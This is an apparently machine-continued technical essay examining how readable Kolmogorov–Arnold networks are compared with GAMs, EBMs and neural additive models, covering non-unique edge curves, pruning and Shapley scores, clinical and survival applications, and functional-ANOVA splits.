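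Within that group, GAMs, GA2Ms and EBMs form one family, neural additive models a second, and KANs a third. Two more families are networks that explain a prediction through weighted concepts and networks that explain it through a linear summary of the computation. Gao and colleagues call KANs a "more radical departure" from standard networks. They also warn that KANs can be slow and unstable to train and often predict less accurately than standard networks as the model or the number of features grows.

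KANs have been called transparent because each inner curve φ can be plotted. But in a KAN with a hidden layer, such a curve shows only what a feature adds to one hidden node, whereas a shape function shows the feature's entire contribution to the score.

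## What can no longer be read from the curves once layers are stacked?

A KAN with a hidden layer lacks some of the guarantees of a GAM, although each of its parts is still a curve that can be plotted.

### Computing the score by hand

The edge functions and the connections between them are the entire model, so a reader with all the plots can work out any prediction. In a network with one hidden layer, the reader looks up each feature's value on that feature's curves and, for each hidden node, adds the heights read from the curves that lead to it. The reader then looks up each sum on that node's outer curve and adds the results to get the prediction.

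Completeness holds only in this weaker sense. In a GAM, the plotted heights add up to the score, but in a KAN only the heights in the last layer do, and the horizontal axes of those plots show hidden sums instead of inputs such as age or blood pressure.

### The effect of one feature

Separability does not survive. If zq stands for the sum at hidden node q, the score of a KAN with one hidden layer is

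f(x) = g1(z1) + g2(z2) + ... + gH(zH)

If feature xp rises slightly, the sum zq changes at the rate φ′qp(xp), the slope of the curve from that feature to node q. The outer curve then turns this into a change in the score at the rate g′q(zq). By the chain rule, the total effect is

∂f/∂xp = Σq g′q(zq) × φ′qp(xp)

A reader can see φ′qp(xp) on the plot for xp. The other factor, g′q(zq), depends on zq, which depends on all the features. The same step in xp can therefore change the output by a different amount, and even in a different direction, for two people with the same value of xp. In a GAM, the outer curve is a straight line with a slope of 1, so the formula reduces to the slope of one shape function.

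Differentiating again with respect to another feature xr gives the interaction between the two:

∂²f/∂xp∂xr = Σq g″q(zq) × φ′qp(xp) × φ′qr(xr)

Two features can interact only through a hidden node that receives both and has a bent outer curve. If all the outer curves are straight, every interaction term is zero and the network is a GAM.

Some conclusions can still be read from the curves. If every curve between age and the output rises, all the products in the first formula are positive, so the score rises with age for everyone. If all the curves that leave a feature are flat, the feature has no effect. A feature can also have no effect when its curves are not flat, because large contributions through different nodes can cancel. If some routes to the output raise the score and others lower it, a reader has to work out the slopes for each person.

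Editing a curve also becomes harder. When the physician in the sepsis example straightened part of the temperature curve, all children with the same temperature got the same change in score. In a KAN, temperature has one curve per hidden node, and straightening any of them would change those children's scores by different amounts.

### Two sets of curves for one product

The product xy is a small example of how little a reader can learn from a single curve. Liu and colleagues compute it in two ways with two hidden nodes. Version A is the identity they use to build a network by hand, and version B is the solution their trained network found.

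| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)² | ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²) |
| Curves into node 1 | x and y | x and y |
| Outer curve of node 1 | ¼z² | ½z² |
| Curves into node 2 | x and −y | x² and y² |
| Outer curve of node 2 | −¼z² | −½z |

In version A, both curves for x are rising straight lines. Someone reading them as shape functions would conclude that raising x always raises the output. In version B, one curve is a rising line and the other is a parabola, so the same reader would conclude that part of the effect changes direction at zero. Both conclusions are wrong, because raising x by 1 changes the product by y.

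For example, raising x from 1 to 2 adds 3 if y is 3 and subtracts 3 if y is −3:

| Change in output | y = 3 | y = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, through node 1 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Version A, through node 2 | +0.75 | −2.25 |
| Version B, through node 1 | +4.5 | −1.5 |
| Version B, through node 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total in both versions | +3 | −3 |

A reader can get the numbers 3 and −3 only by following x through both nodes with a particular value of y, because no single curve in either network contains them. The chain rule gives the general slope with respect to x, which is ½(x + y) − ½(x − y) in version A and (x + y) − x in version B. Both equal y.

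The two networks make the same prediction for every x and y, so no dataset can show which one is right. Concurvity leaves the curves of an additive model undetermined only if the features are related in the data, but the curves here stay undetermined even with unlimited, noise-free data covering every combination of x and y.

### How much the curves can change

Versions A and B are not the only solutions. For any number s other than zero,

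xy = ¼(sx + y/s)² − ¼(sx − y/s)²

With s = 1 this is version A. With s = 2, the lines for x are four times as steep as the lines for y, which suggests that x matters more, although the product treats x and y alike. Version B has a similar freedom. For any number c,

xy = [½(x + y)² + c(x + y)] − [½x² + cx + ½y² + cy]

The curve for x in the second bracket has its lowest point at x = −c. An analyst could therefore move the apparent turning point anywhere by choosing c, without changing any prediction.

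Other changes are possible in every KAN:

- Adding a constant to a curve that enters a hidden node has no effect if the outer curve moves sideways by the same amount.
- Doubling all the curves that enter a node has no effect if the outer curve becomes twice as wide.
- Turning all those curves upside down has no effect if the outer curve becomes its mirror image.

The direction of an inner curve cannot be interpreted without the outer curve. Analysts can fix the offset, scale and direction of the inner curves by convention, for example by centring them, fixing the spread of each hidden sum and requiring one chosen curve to rise.

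A network with a single hidden node has no other freedom, provided that a few conditions hold. Suppose that at least two features have an effect, all the curves are smooth, none of their slopes is ever zero, and every combination of feature values can occur. The effect of a small step in x1, divided by the effect of a small step in x2, is then

[g′(z) φ′1(x1)] / [g′(z) φ′2(x2)] = φ′1(x1) / φ′2(x2)

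The outer curve cancels, so the function determines this ratio. If another single node with inner curves ψ1 and ψ2 computes the same function, its ratio must be the same, and therefore

ψ′1(x1) / φ′1(x1) = ψ′2(x2) / φ′2(x2)

The left side can vary only with x1 and the right side only with x2, so both must equal the same constant. Each curve ψ is the matching curve φ multiplied by that constant, plus a shift. For example, with positive x and y, one network might compute x/y as exp(ln x − ln y) and another as 10^(log₁₀ x − log₁₀ y). Their inner curves have the same shape but differ in height by a factor of about 2.3.

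Networks with several hidden nodes have no such protection, and Kolmogorov's theorem, which inspired KANs, is an extreme case. Noorizadegan and colleagues explain that the theorem's inner functions do not depend on the function they help to represent. With 2D + 1 hidden nodes for D features, the same inner curves work for every continuous function and only the outer curves have to change, so plots of the inner curves would contain no information about the function.

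They also describe proofs by Kahane and Hedberg that almost any choice of continuous, increasing inner functions works. Every inner curve could therefore rise, even in a network whose output falls as the features increase. The curves in these constructions can be extremely jagged, and a KAN with a few spline intervals per curve can't represent them. Smoothness therefore narrows the choice in practice but doesn't make it unique, since all the solutions for xy above use only lines and parabolas.

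### Counting curves and paths

The reading effort grows quickly too. A path is a route from a feature to the output, and each path adds one product of slopes to the chain-rule formula. With ten features, the numbers are:

| Model | Curves | Paths | Paths per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| KAN of shape [10, 21, 1] | 231 | 210 | 21 |
| KAN of shape [10, 10, 10, 1] | 210 | 1,000 | 100 |

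The [10, 21, 1] network, whose width Kolmogorov's theorem prescribes for ten features, has 210 inner curves and 21 outer ones. The [10, 10, 10, 1] network has fewer curves but almost five times as many paths, because every path can continue through every node in the next layer. A reader of this deeper network would have to add up 100 products of three slopes each to find the effect of one feature for one person.

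The reader also needs the plots for the other nine features, because those features also contribute to the hidden sums. To work out how ten more years of age would change one patient's score, the reader therefore needs all 231 curves in the [10, 21, 1] network. A GAM requires one curve, and a GA2M with all 45 pairs requires one curve and nine heatmaps.

A standard neural network with the same nodes has as many paths, so KANs are no worse in this respect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that each kind of network can be rewritten as the other.

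### Results from different random starts

Since many sets of curves can represent the same function, the random initialization may decide which set a reader sees. Liu and colleagues give an example with six variables that contain two separate relations, x3 = exp(sin(x1) + x2²) and x5 = x4³. They trained KANs to distinguish these data from versions with each variable shuffled. With one random seed, the network revealed the relation among x1, x2 and x3, and with another it revealed the one between x4 and x5. A user who trained only one of these networks would have found a correct relation but missed the other.

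Extra layers can also make a network harder to read. Liu and colleagues fitted exp(sin(πx) + y²), which needs only one hidden layer, with networks that had one or two more. Some of the extra curves became almost straight diagonal lines, which a reader can ignore because they pass their input on nearly unchanged. But with the usual SiLU base function, the network could learn a complicated structure despite the sparsity penalty. Liu and colleagues call this a pathology of deeper networks that needs more research.

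In the knot example, the KAN's curves pointed to the real part of the meridional translation, a complex number, as the main feature for predicting a knot's signature. DeepMind's earlier analysis of a standard network had found that the signature depends mostly on the imaginary part. Liu and colleagues suggest that subtle algorithmic choices could explain the difference. When they trained models on each part alone, accuracy was 65.0% with the real part and 43.8% with the imaginary part. This supports the KAN's result, but the evidence comes from retraining with fewer features rather than from the curves.

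The random start also affects attempts to turn the curves into formulas. The standard method chooses the best-fitting function for each curve separately. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, point out that several functions often fit a curve almost equally well over the range of the data. A small change in training can then change which one the method chooses, and an early mistake distorts the inputs to later curves.

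Their alternative substitutes each candidate function for a curve in the network, briefly retrains everything and keeps the candidate with the lowest overall error. They tested both methods on ten physics formulas with a list of 25 functions. For one formula, the standard method's mean squared error averaged 1,310 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210, while the alternative's averaged 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.39. For another formula, the averages were nearly the same, at 0.00072 and 0.00064.

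The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the standard method, because Sovrano and colleagues switched off its optional setting that favors simple functions. The seeds also changed which records the models were trained on, so the spread is not due to the random start alone. Most importantly, a formula with low error predicts well but may still have the wrong form. None of these experiments measures how much individual edge functions differ between seeds. Doing so would require first matching the hidden nodes across seeds and removing their arbitrary scales and signs.

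### Scoring the importance of hidden nodes

With hundreds of curves, users need a way to choose which to look at. Liu and colleagues' pruning method averages the absolute height of each curve over the data. It keeps a hidden node only if the largest average among its incoming curves and the largest among its outgoing curves both exceed a threshold, 0.01 by default.

The freedoms described above make this score unreliable. If an analyst multiplies all the curves entering a node by 0.001 and narrows the outer curve by the same factor, every prediction stays the same. But the incoming score can fall below 0.01, in which case pruning would remove a node that the function needs. This rescaling even lowers the sparsity penalty, because it shrinks the inner curves' output values and leaves the outer curve's unchanged.

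The scores also depend on which data the user feeds into the network. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, trained networks with five hidden nodes on inputs between −1 and 1. They then computed the importance of each node on the whole range and on each half. These are their results for the product of two features:

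| Score | Range | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | −1 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Default | −1 to 0 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Default | 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Shapley | −1 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Shapley | −1 to 0 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Shapley | 0 to 1 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

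By the default score, node 2 is the most important on the whole range, but node 1 is the most important on each half. The default scores for the half ranges add up to more than 1, so their order is more informative than their size. The Shapley-based score, which Fan and colleagues propose as a replacement, ranks node 2 highest on the whole range and on both halves. It measures how much the network's average output changes when a node joins a group of other nodes in its layer, averaged over all possible groups.

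Choosing the wrong nodes can make the final formula wrong. When Fan and colleagues chose the nodes using data from half of the range, pruning by the Shapley score gave x1x2 plus a constant. Pruning by the default score gave −0.01x2 + 0.01e^x1 plus a constant, which is nearly flat. Yet each function in this wrong formula fitted its own curve well, with an R² of at least 0.96. For two of the four test functions, however, both scores selected the same nodes and led to the same formula.

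The new score also has a weakness in networks with one hidden layer, which Fan and colleagues used for all four of their test functions. The output of such a network is a sum over the hidden nodes, so a node adds the same amount whichever other nodes are present. By their definition, its Shapley value is then the average of its outer curve, gq(zq), over the data. Raising one outer curve by 5 and lowering another by 5 changes both scores but leaves all the predictions unchanged. A node that adds 1 for half of the people and subtracts 1 for the other half gets a score of zero, the same as a node that does nothing.

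A node can matter a lot in one population and very little in another, just as the share of variance due to an interaction depends on the population. So it isn't clear that a node's importance should stay the same when the data change.

### Summarising every curve in a language model

*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026) examines far more curves than a person could practically read. Language models usually alternate between attention layers, which pass information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word's internal representation separately. The paper's model has about ten million parameters and uses KAN layers for its six feed-forward layers. Each KAN layer has one curve for every pairing of its 384 inputs and 384 outputs, which makes 147,456 curves per layer and 884,736 in total. Looking at each one for ten seconds would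 take more than a year of full-time work.

Alves and Vicente had a program reconstruct and summarise every curve. Of these curves, 87.8% were clearly bent and only 0.4% were practically inactive. Removing the least active 20% to 25% barely increased the model's error, whereas removing 10% at random increased it more than removing the least active 30%. Reconstructing the curves therefore helps find parts the model can do without. However, a standard network tolerated about as much pruning when they ranked its hidden units by activity on real data.

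Other results depended on how flexible the curves were. Alves and Vicente took the 50 most active curves in each layer and tried to fit them with six simple functions, such as a cubic or a sigmoid. With splines on two intervals, 97% of the curves fit almost perfectly. The share fell to 18.7% with five intervals and 13.3% with ten. They consider the three models' validation losses comparable, although the loss with ten intervals (0.371) was 29% higher than with two (0.288). Even an untrained network with two intervals reached about 63%, so much of the apparent simplicity comes from the splines rather than from what the model learned about language.

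Alves and Vicente say that good fits are not symbolic laws, and that claims about causal circuits would require separate experiments. They repeated the analysis with three random seeds, and the share of bent curves stayed between 88.25% and 88.43%. That share is stable across the seeds, but two networks can have the same share of bent curves without having any curve in common.

The axes are also hard to interpret. Each feed-forward layer is a single KAN layer, so each of its outputs is an additive model of its 384 inputs, and every curve shows exactly what one input contributes to one output. But the inputs are unnamed internal activations. A reader of a medical GAM knows what age means, but nobody knows in advance what input 17 of the fourth layer represents.

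### When pruning makes a network readable

Supporters of KANs can reply that a network with hundreds of curves should be simplified before anyone reads it, as Liu and colleagues recommend. Their procedure works well if the true function has a simple structure that a small network can match. One of their examples is tanh(5(x1⁴ + x2⁴ + x3⁴ − 1)), which imitates a sudden change between two physical states. A KAN learned the fourth powers and the outer tanh. A single hidden node can compute this function, so apart from changes in scale and shift, few other curves could produce the same output and mislead the reader.

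Formulas can resolve the ambiguity of the product, because multiplying out either version A or version B gives xy. The formula is therefore readable even though the curves are not. This works only if the coefficients are nearly exact. If training gave 0.26(x + y)² − 0.24(x − y)², multiplying out would give xy + 0.02x² + 0.02y², and the user would have to decide whether the small terms are real.

Liu and colleagues' physics examples include such a decision. In one model of a quantum system, the boundary between spread-out and confined states follows αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the energy and α and λ describe the potential. After the user had restricted the curves to lines and parabolas, the software produced

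1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0

This formula classified 99.0% of the states correctly, compared with 99.2% for the true one. Liu and colleagues treat the four terms that contain only E or only α as negligible and delete them. Dividing the rest by 21.06 gives αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 = 0, which has the right form. But it puts the boundary at λ = 1.21 instead of 1 when αE is zero, so the deleted terms were probably compensating for errors in the others. A user who didn't know the theory would have had little reason to delete those particular terms.

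Pruning can also make a network smaller without making it easier to understand. On a collection of physics equations, the pruned KANs were usually smaller than the ones Liu and colleagues had designed by hand. They say this may complicate interpretation, because the network packs the information into less space than people are comfortable with.

A short formula exists for the knot data, but its form doesn't suit a KAN. DeepMind's researchers had found that the ratio λμr/(μr² + μi²) predicts the signature with 83.1% accuracy, where μr and μi are the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation and λ is the longitudinal translation. A KAN with two hidden nodes reached 84.0%, but its formula is a long combination of nested exponentials, sines and arctangents that looks nothing like a ratio. Liu and colleagues obtained a similar ratio, with 82.8% accuracy, only after assuming that the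 answer was one polynomial divided by another.

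## Does a Kolmogorov–Arnold network kept additive improve on older additive models?

Removing the hidden layers from a KAN restores both guarantees of a GAM, completeness and separability. For this reason, several recent models have little or no mixing between features. Since analysts already have spline GAMs, EBMs and NAMs, the new models need a further advantage over them.

### KAAM and Logistic-KAN

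Almodóvar, Apellániz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Clinical Classification with Kolgomorov-Arnold Networks*, propose two models for predicting diagnoses from tables of patient data. The Kolmogorov–Arnold Additive Model (KAAM) is a KAN with a single layer. It computes one additive score for each class p, such as "no diabetes" or "prediabetes":

fp(x) = αp + gp1(x1) + gp2(x2) + ... + gpM(xM)

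The probability of a class is e^fp divided by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the two scores, so one curve per feature describes the whole model.

Logistic-KAN replaces the additive scores with the outputs of a KAN, for which tuning selects zero, one or two hidden layers of five nodes each. It is the same model as KAAM when it has no hidden layers, but adding any makes it lose separability, as in other KANs.

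With three or more classes, a KAAM curve can mislead when read alone, because adding the same curve to every class's score changes none of the probabilities. In the published formulas for a dataset of hospital admissions, one more unit of age lowers the three class scores by 0.050, 0.112 and 0.092. The first class's curve falls with age, but its probability rises for every patient because the other two scores fall faster. The log-odds between two classes are still a sum of separate feature effects. For example, one more unit of age always adds 0.062 to the log-odds of the first class against the second.

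### The patient-level plots

Almodóvar and colleagues illustrate their plots with survey data on heart disease. After training, they replaced KAAM's curves with formulas. These are the contributions to the log-odds that the formulas give for two people in the test set:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −4.28 | −4.28 |
| Age | +1.20 | +2.18 |
| General health | +1.61 | +1.61 |
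| High cholesterol | +0.49 | +0.49 |
| Male | 0 | +1.40 |
| Smoker | 0 | +0.21 |
| Physical health | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Score | −1.10 | +1.49 |
| Risk | 25% | 82% |

(The published risk for patient B is 81%, and the difference comes from rounded coefficients.) Sex accounts for more than half of the gap between the two scores, and age for most of the rest.

A radar plot presents the same information as probabilities. Each axis shows the risk for an average patient after one feature's contribution is replaced with the current patient's. These risks don't add up to the current patient's risk, and a feature's effect on the average patient's probability can differ from its effect on the current patient's.

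KAAM can also find similar patients in the training data. It measures the distance between two patients' feature contributions, so a difference in an unimportant feature hardly counts. Patient B did not have heart disease, and neither did four of the five most similar patients, although the model gave each of them a risk above 80%. Almodóvar and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model overestimates risk for patients like B.

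The problem seems to be more general. Only about 35% of the test patients to whom KAAM gave a risk of at least 50% had the disease. A likely cause is class balancing, a training option that gives rare cases more weight. There were almost ten healthy people for each person with heart disease, so full balancing would multiply the predicted odds by almost ten. If tuning chose this option, patient B's predicted risk of 81% corresponds to a real risk of about 31%. The curves still put patients in a sensible order, but a doctor shouldn't read the output as a probability of disease.

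Almodóvar and colleagues also rank the features by the variance of their contributions. They find that SHAP gives a similar ranking, which they say confirms the method. But when SHAP is applied to an additive model, it only recovers the model's own centred curves, so the two rankings would largely agree even if those curves were wrong about heart disease.

### The six clinical datasets

Almodóvar and colleagues tested accuracy on six public datasets, using samples of 1,000 patients from five and all 569 patients from the sixth. They ranked the models on each dataset by five measures and averaged the reciprocals of the ranks, so first place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and third as 1/3.

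| Model | All measures | AUC | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic-KAN | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| KAAM | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| NAM | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Standard neural network | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Logistic regression leads on AUC, the only one of the five measures that doesn't depend on a cut-off between positive and negative predictions. A model also gets a higher reciprocal rank for even a tiny lead. On the heart data, the AUCs of the top four models range only from 0.89 to 0.91, and their 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.05 or more in each direction.

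The differences are larger on a dataset with seven categories of body weight, from underweight to severe obesity. Logistic-KAN classified 98% of the patients correctly, KAAM 95%, the random forest 91% and logistic regression 70%. This is good evidence that curves can do better than straight lines, but the comparison doesn't include an EBM or a spline GAM, which also use curves, so it provides no evidence that KAAM is better than either.

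The only other additive model with curves is the NAM, and its training evidently failed on all but the breast cancer data, where its AUC was 0.98 and KAAM's rounded to 1.00. On the heart data, it predicted that nobody had heart disease. This gave it an accuracy of 0.90, because about 90% of people didn't have the disease, but an F1-score of 0. Its AUC was 0.38, which is worse than guessing. The standard neural network had the same three scores. On a two-class version of the obesity data, the NAM ranked patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.89, but again had an F1-score of 0. The NAM software couldn't handle the three datasets with more than two classes. The NAM's overall value of 0.37 is also doubtful, because its values on the five measures all lie between 0.20 and 0.30.

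Unequal tuning may explain part of the gap. The search covered 324 combinations of settings for Logistic-KAN and 108 for KAAM, compared with 16 for the random forest, 12 for the NAM, eight for the neural network and four for logistic regression. Every model except the NAM and the neural network had the option of class balancing, which could have fixed those two models' F1-scores, though probably not an AUC below 0.5. The NAM's low scores, like those of Zschech and colleagues' untuned NAMs, probably reflect the training more than what NAMs can do.

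### Boosting small KANs

Mohr and Frochte (2026), in *GB–KAN*, replace the trees in gradient boosting with small KANs. Each of these KANs computes

f(x) = Σj wj φ(Σk ujk sjk(xk))

The curves s are learned splines, u and w are learned weights, and φ is a fixed function such as the identity or the ReLU. If φ is the identity, every small KAN is additive and so is their sum, which makes the model a GAM that resembles an EBM with splines in place of trees. If φ is the ReLU, the features interact and the model loses the guarantees of additivity.

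On Californian house prices, GB-KAN had an RMSE of 0.49, close to XGBoost's 0.45. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests on the same data, the NAM and the EBM both had errors of about 0.56, and a purely additive spline model that Cheon and colleagues tested had about 0.55. Different test splits can explain small differences, but 0.49 seems too low for a purely additive model, so GB-KAN probably used interactions here. If so, its plotted curves are summaries, like partial dependence plots, and don't add up to the prediction.

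On data from 442 diabetes patients, GB-KAN had an RMSE of 53.8, compared with 54.8 for a linear model and 60.5 for XGBoost. On the breast cancer data, its AUC was 0.997, against 0.995 for the best boosted-tree model. Mohr and Frochte list twelve baselines, from linear models to boosted trees and a transformer, but no EBM, NAM or spline GAM.

The GB-KAN paper describes its curves as smooth and stable. The method has a smoothness penalty on differences between neighbouring spline coefficients, much like FLAM's penalty on neighbouring heights, and another penalty that removes whole features. However, the training procedure sets the smoothness penalty to zero by default. By the paper's own measure, GB-KAN's curves were the roughest of the three compared, scoring 2,018 against 1,466 for SHAP curves from XGBoost and 762 for curves from a neural network. But they were the most stable across training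 folds, with an average correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.75 for XGBoost and 0.68 for the neural network. Both alternatives are post hoc explanations of black boxes, though, and an EBM's curves might be just as stable as GB-KAN's.

In Mohr and Frochte's credit model, external risk scores of 20 to 30 strongly favour approval, while scores around 40 count against it. They call the model's patterns plausible, but a risk score should normally affect approval in only one direction, so the reversal may come from a range with few applicants.

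### Survival times

Jose, Francis and Kattumannil (2025), in *A Structured Nonparametric Framework for Nonlinear Accelerated Failure Time Models (KAN-AFT)*, apply KANs to the time until an event such as death. An accelerated failure time model predicts the logarithm of that time:

log T = η(x) + noise

In the classical version, η is a sum of linear functions, one per feature. If η is instead a sum of curves, changing a feature with curve f from a to b multiplies the predicted time by e^(f(b) − f(a)) for every patient. This factor is a convenient way to describe the feature's separable effect.

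KAN-AFT starts with an additive KAN and adds a hidden layer only if the curves don't fit well enough. It then prunes the network and converts the remaining curves into formulas. Many patients are still alive when a study ends, so only a minimum survival time is known for them. Jose and colleagues tried three standard ways to handle this. The table compares the best of the three KAN versions with the best of three linear models by C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks correctly.

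| Dataset | Patients | Hidden layer | KAN-AFT | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 137 | none | 0.731 | 0.729 |
| Breast cancer | 686 | none | 0.693 | 0.709 |
| Liver disease | 418 | 2 or 3 nodes | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Heart failure | 299 | 2 or 3 nodes | 0.762 | 0.759 |

The differences are small, and the test sets contain only a fifth of the patients. The heart failure test set has about 60 people, and the best KAN version did much better on them than on its training data (0.762 against 0.670), probably by luck. KAN-AFT clearly beat DeepAFT, a neural network for survival times, on most datasets. Jose and colleagues did not compare KAN-AFT with a spline survival model, the older method most similar to their additive version.

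A hidden layer doesn't always produce interactions. The best liver disease model has three hidden nodes, but no term in its final formula contains more than one feature, so the formula is a GAM. The heart failure formulas do mix features, and they are much harder to interpret. To explain the best one, Jose and colleagues drop a squared term and discuss what remains. That model includes ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, but not platelet count. The reverse is true of another version, fitted to the same data with a different treatment of the incomplete survival times.

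### What is new

KAAM can represent essentially the same curves as a spline GAM. Noorizadegan and colleagues note that, for a single feature, a KAN without hidden layers differs from older models only in how it is trained. Any advantage must therefore come from the training method, the penalties, the plots or the formulas.

Almodóvar and colleagues argue that KANs can be trained by gradient descent, while older GAMs rely on methods that aren't differentiable. This is true of GAMs built from boosted trees, but not of those built from penalised splines. For a numerical outcome, a spline GAM's curves can be solved for directly, and gradient descent with the same penalty could at best find the same curves, usually more slowly. Gradient descent is more useful when the additive model is part of a larger network or has an unusual loss.

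The penalties could make a real difference to the curves. A spline GAM usually penalises wiggly curves, whereas KAAM penalises large ones, which helps to remove unimportant features. KAAM therefore penalises a small but jagged curve only lightly. An analyst could use either penalty, or both, with either model.

The patient-level plots need only a list of contributions, which any GAM provides. *Functional anatomy of Pythia–Herwig differences with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) makes good use of such a list in physics. It trains an additive KAN to distinguish particle collisions simulated by two programs, Pythia and Herwig. The network's score is the logarithm of how much more likely an event is under one program than the other. The exponential of the score is therefore a product of one factor per feature, and a physicist can use a single factor to make one program's events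 resemble the other's.

Chattopadhyay learns these factors from an early stage of the simulation and applies them to later stages. The factor for the number of particles in a jet can remain useful, but the factors for the jet's shape may not. With eight features, he can also test all 256 combinations of factors without retraining. He trains a deeper KAN to see how much the additive one misses. He chose KANs for this structure rather than their accuracy, and a spline GAM would have provided the same factors.

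Formulas are the most distinctive output. On the heart data, replacing KAAM's splines with formulas left accuracy at 83%. But a formula isn't always easier to read than a plot. The heart disease formula has two age terms, 1.15 sin(0.79a + 0.60) and −1.09 sin(0.80a − 2.59). They look different but are almost the same curve, probably because the model learned one curve per class and converted each separately. Their sum peaks at about 1.25 standard deviations above the average age, then declines, so the formula gives the oldest people a slightly lower risk. A reader would notice the decline more easily in a plot.

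The three class formulas for the hospital admissions data contain an absolute value, a logarithm and a sine of race. These functions are meaningless for a category, and a table with one height per group would be clearer. For an average patient, the lung cancer formula gives a log survival time close to zero, which would mean about one day. Jose and colleagues presumably rescaled the survival times, so a reader can't calculate how much a feature lengthens survival without knowing the scale.

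A fair test would train a KAAM, a penalised spline GAM and an EBM without pair terms on the same data splits, with equal effort on tuning. It should include datasets with more than a few hundred patients, and some with outcomes generated from known curves, as in Chang and colleagues' experiments, to show which model best recovers them. Fitting the same spline basis with the same penalty, once by gradient descent and once by a direct solution, could then separate the effect of the training method from that of the penalty. Fitting formulas to the GAM's curves as well would show whether a KAN is needed for that step.

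Almodóvar and colleagues, Mohr and Frochte, and Jose and colleagues did not run this comparison. Cheon and colleagues (2026) came closer. They compared boosted Kolmogorov–Arnold units with EBMs and also tested an additive spline model, but they did not include an additive KAN.

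## Can a model with many-way interactions be turned back into readable curves?

An additive KAN is readable because its features never mix. Another approach is to let a model mix features freely, then split it into main effects, pair surfaces and a remainder that contains every interaction of three or more features. The functional ANOVA makes this split unique once an analyst has chosen how to average over the features. The analyst can then plot the main effects and pair surfaces. The remainder has no useful plot, but the analyst can measure how much of the variation in the predictions comes from it.

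### Splitting the product xy

Suppose x and y are independent and uniform between 0 and 2, so each has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/3. Their product splits into

xy = 1 + (x − 1) + (y − 1) + (x − 1)(y − 1)

The constant is the average product, the next two terms are the main effects, and the last term is the pair surface. Each main effect has a variance of 1/3, and the pair surface has a variance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The total is 7/9, so the main effects account for 6/7 of the variance. If x and y instead range from −1 to 1, their means are zero, so both main effects vanish and the pair surface accounts for all of the variance.

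Two KANs with quite different edge functions can both compute xy. The split is the same for both, because it depends only on the function they compute and the population.

Even with a share of 6/7, the curves are a poor guide for some people. The main effect of x is a line with a slope of 1, which is right only if y is 1. If y is 0, raising x changes nothing, and if y is 2, it has twice the effect shown by the curve.

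When the product includes a third feature that also ranges from 0 to 2, the main effects account for 73% of the variance, the pair surfaces for 24% and the remainder for less than 3%. A model that is only a three-way product can therefore look almost completely readable.

### Boosting one unit at a time

Cheon and colleagues use this split in MJBoost, a boosting method that adds one Kolmogorov–Arnold unit per round where an EBM would add a small tree. Unlike GB-KAN, it learns the outer curve of each unit, so every round can add an interaction of any order. The fitting works as follows:

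1. Start with the average outcome. If cross-validation favours it, add a penalised spline GAM to capture the main effects.
2. Compute the residuals and choose features for the next unit, either all of them or a random half, up to a maximum of 12.
3. Hold the unit's inner sum z fixed and fit the outer curve g to the residuals with a penalised spline.
4. Hold g fixed and refit all the inner curves together.
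5. Alternate between steps 3 and 4 three times, then add 0.3 times the unit to the model.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when 50 units in a row have failed to improve predictions on held-out data.

Step 4 uses the adjusted values described earlier for GAMs with an unknown link, but replaces the outcome with the residual. It weights each person by the squared slope of g at their inner sum. Where g is flat, changing the inner sum hardly affects the prediction, so people whose inner sums fall there have little influence on the inner curves. Both steps solve a system of linear equations directly, without gradient descent.

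The alternation also needs a starting point. An additive fit is one option, but it finds nothing if the residual is xy and both features range from −1 to 1. MJBoost therefore also tries directions along which the residual bends. It computes the average of

r (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ

where r is the residual, x is the list of features and x̄ is their mean. For the residual xy, this matrix has zeros on the diagonal and 1/9 in the other two cells. Its eigenvectors point along x + y and x − y. Two units that start from these sums can square them, and the difference of the squares is 4xy.

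A finished MJBoost model averages five such sequences of up to 4,000 units each. Nobody could read the units, so the model's readability depends entirely on the split.

### Why the averages are easy to compute

The main effect of age is the average prediction at each age, minus the overall average. For a black box, this means averaging over every combination of the other features.

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold unit, age matters only through the height of its inner curve, t. The other features add some amount S to the inner sum, so the unit's average output at that age is

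H(t) = average of g(t + S)

The calculation needs only the distribution of the single number S. If the features are independent, a program can build this distribution one feature at a time, adding each through an operation called convolution. For example, suppose a second feature adds 0 or 1 to S and a third adds 0 or 2, each with equal probability. S is then 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. If g squares its input, H(t) is t² + 3t + 3.5. Each further feature requires only one more convolution, even though it multiplies the number of possible combinations of feature values.

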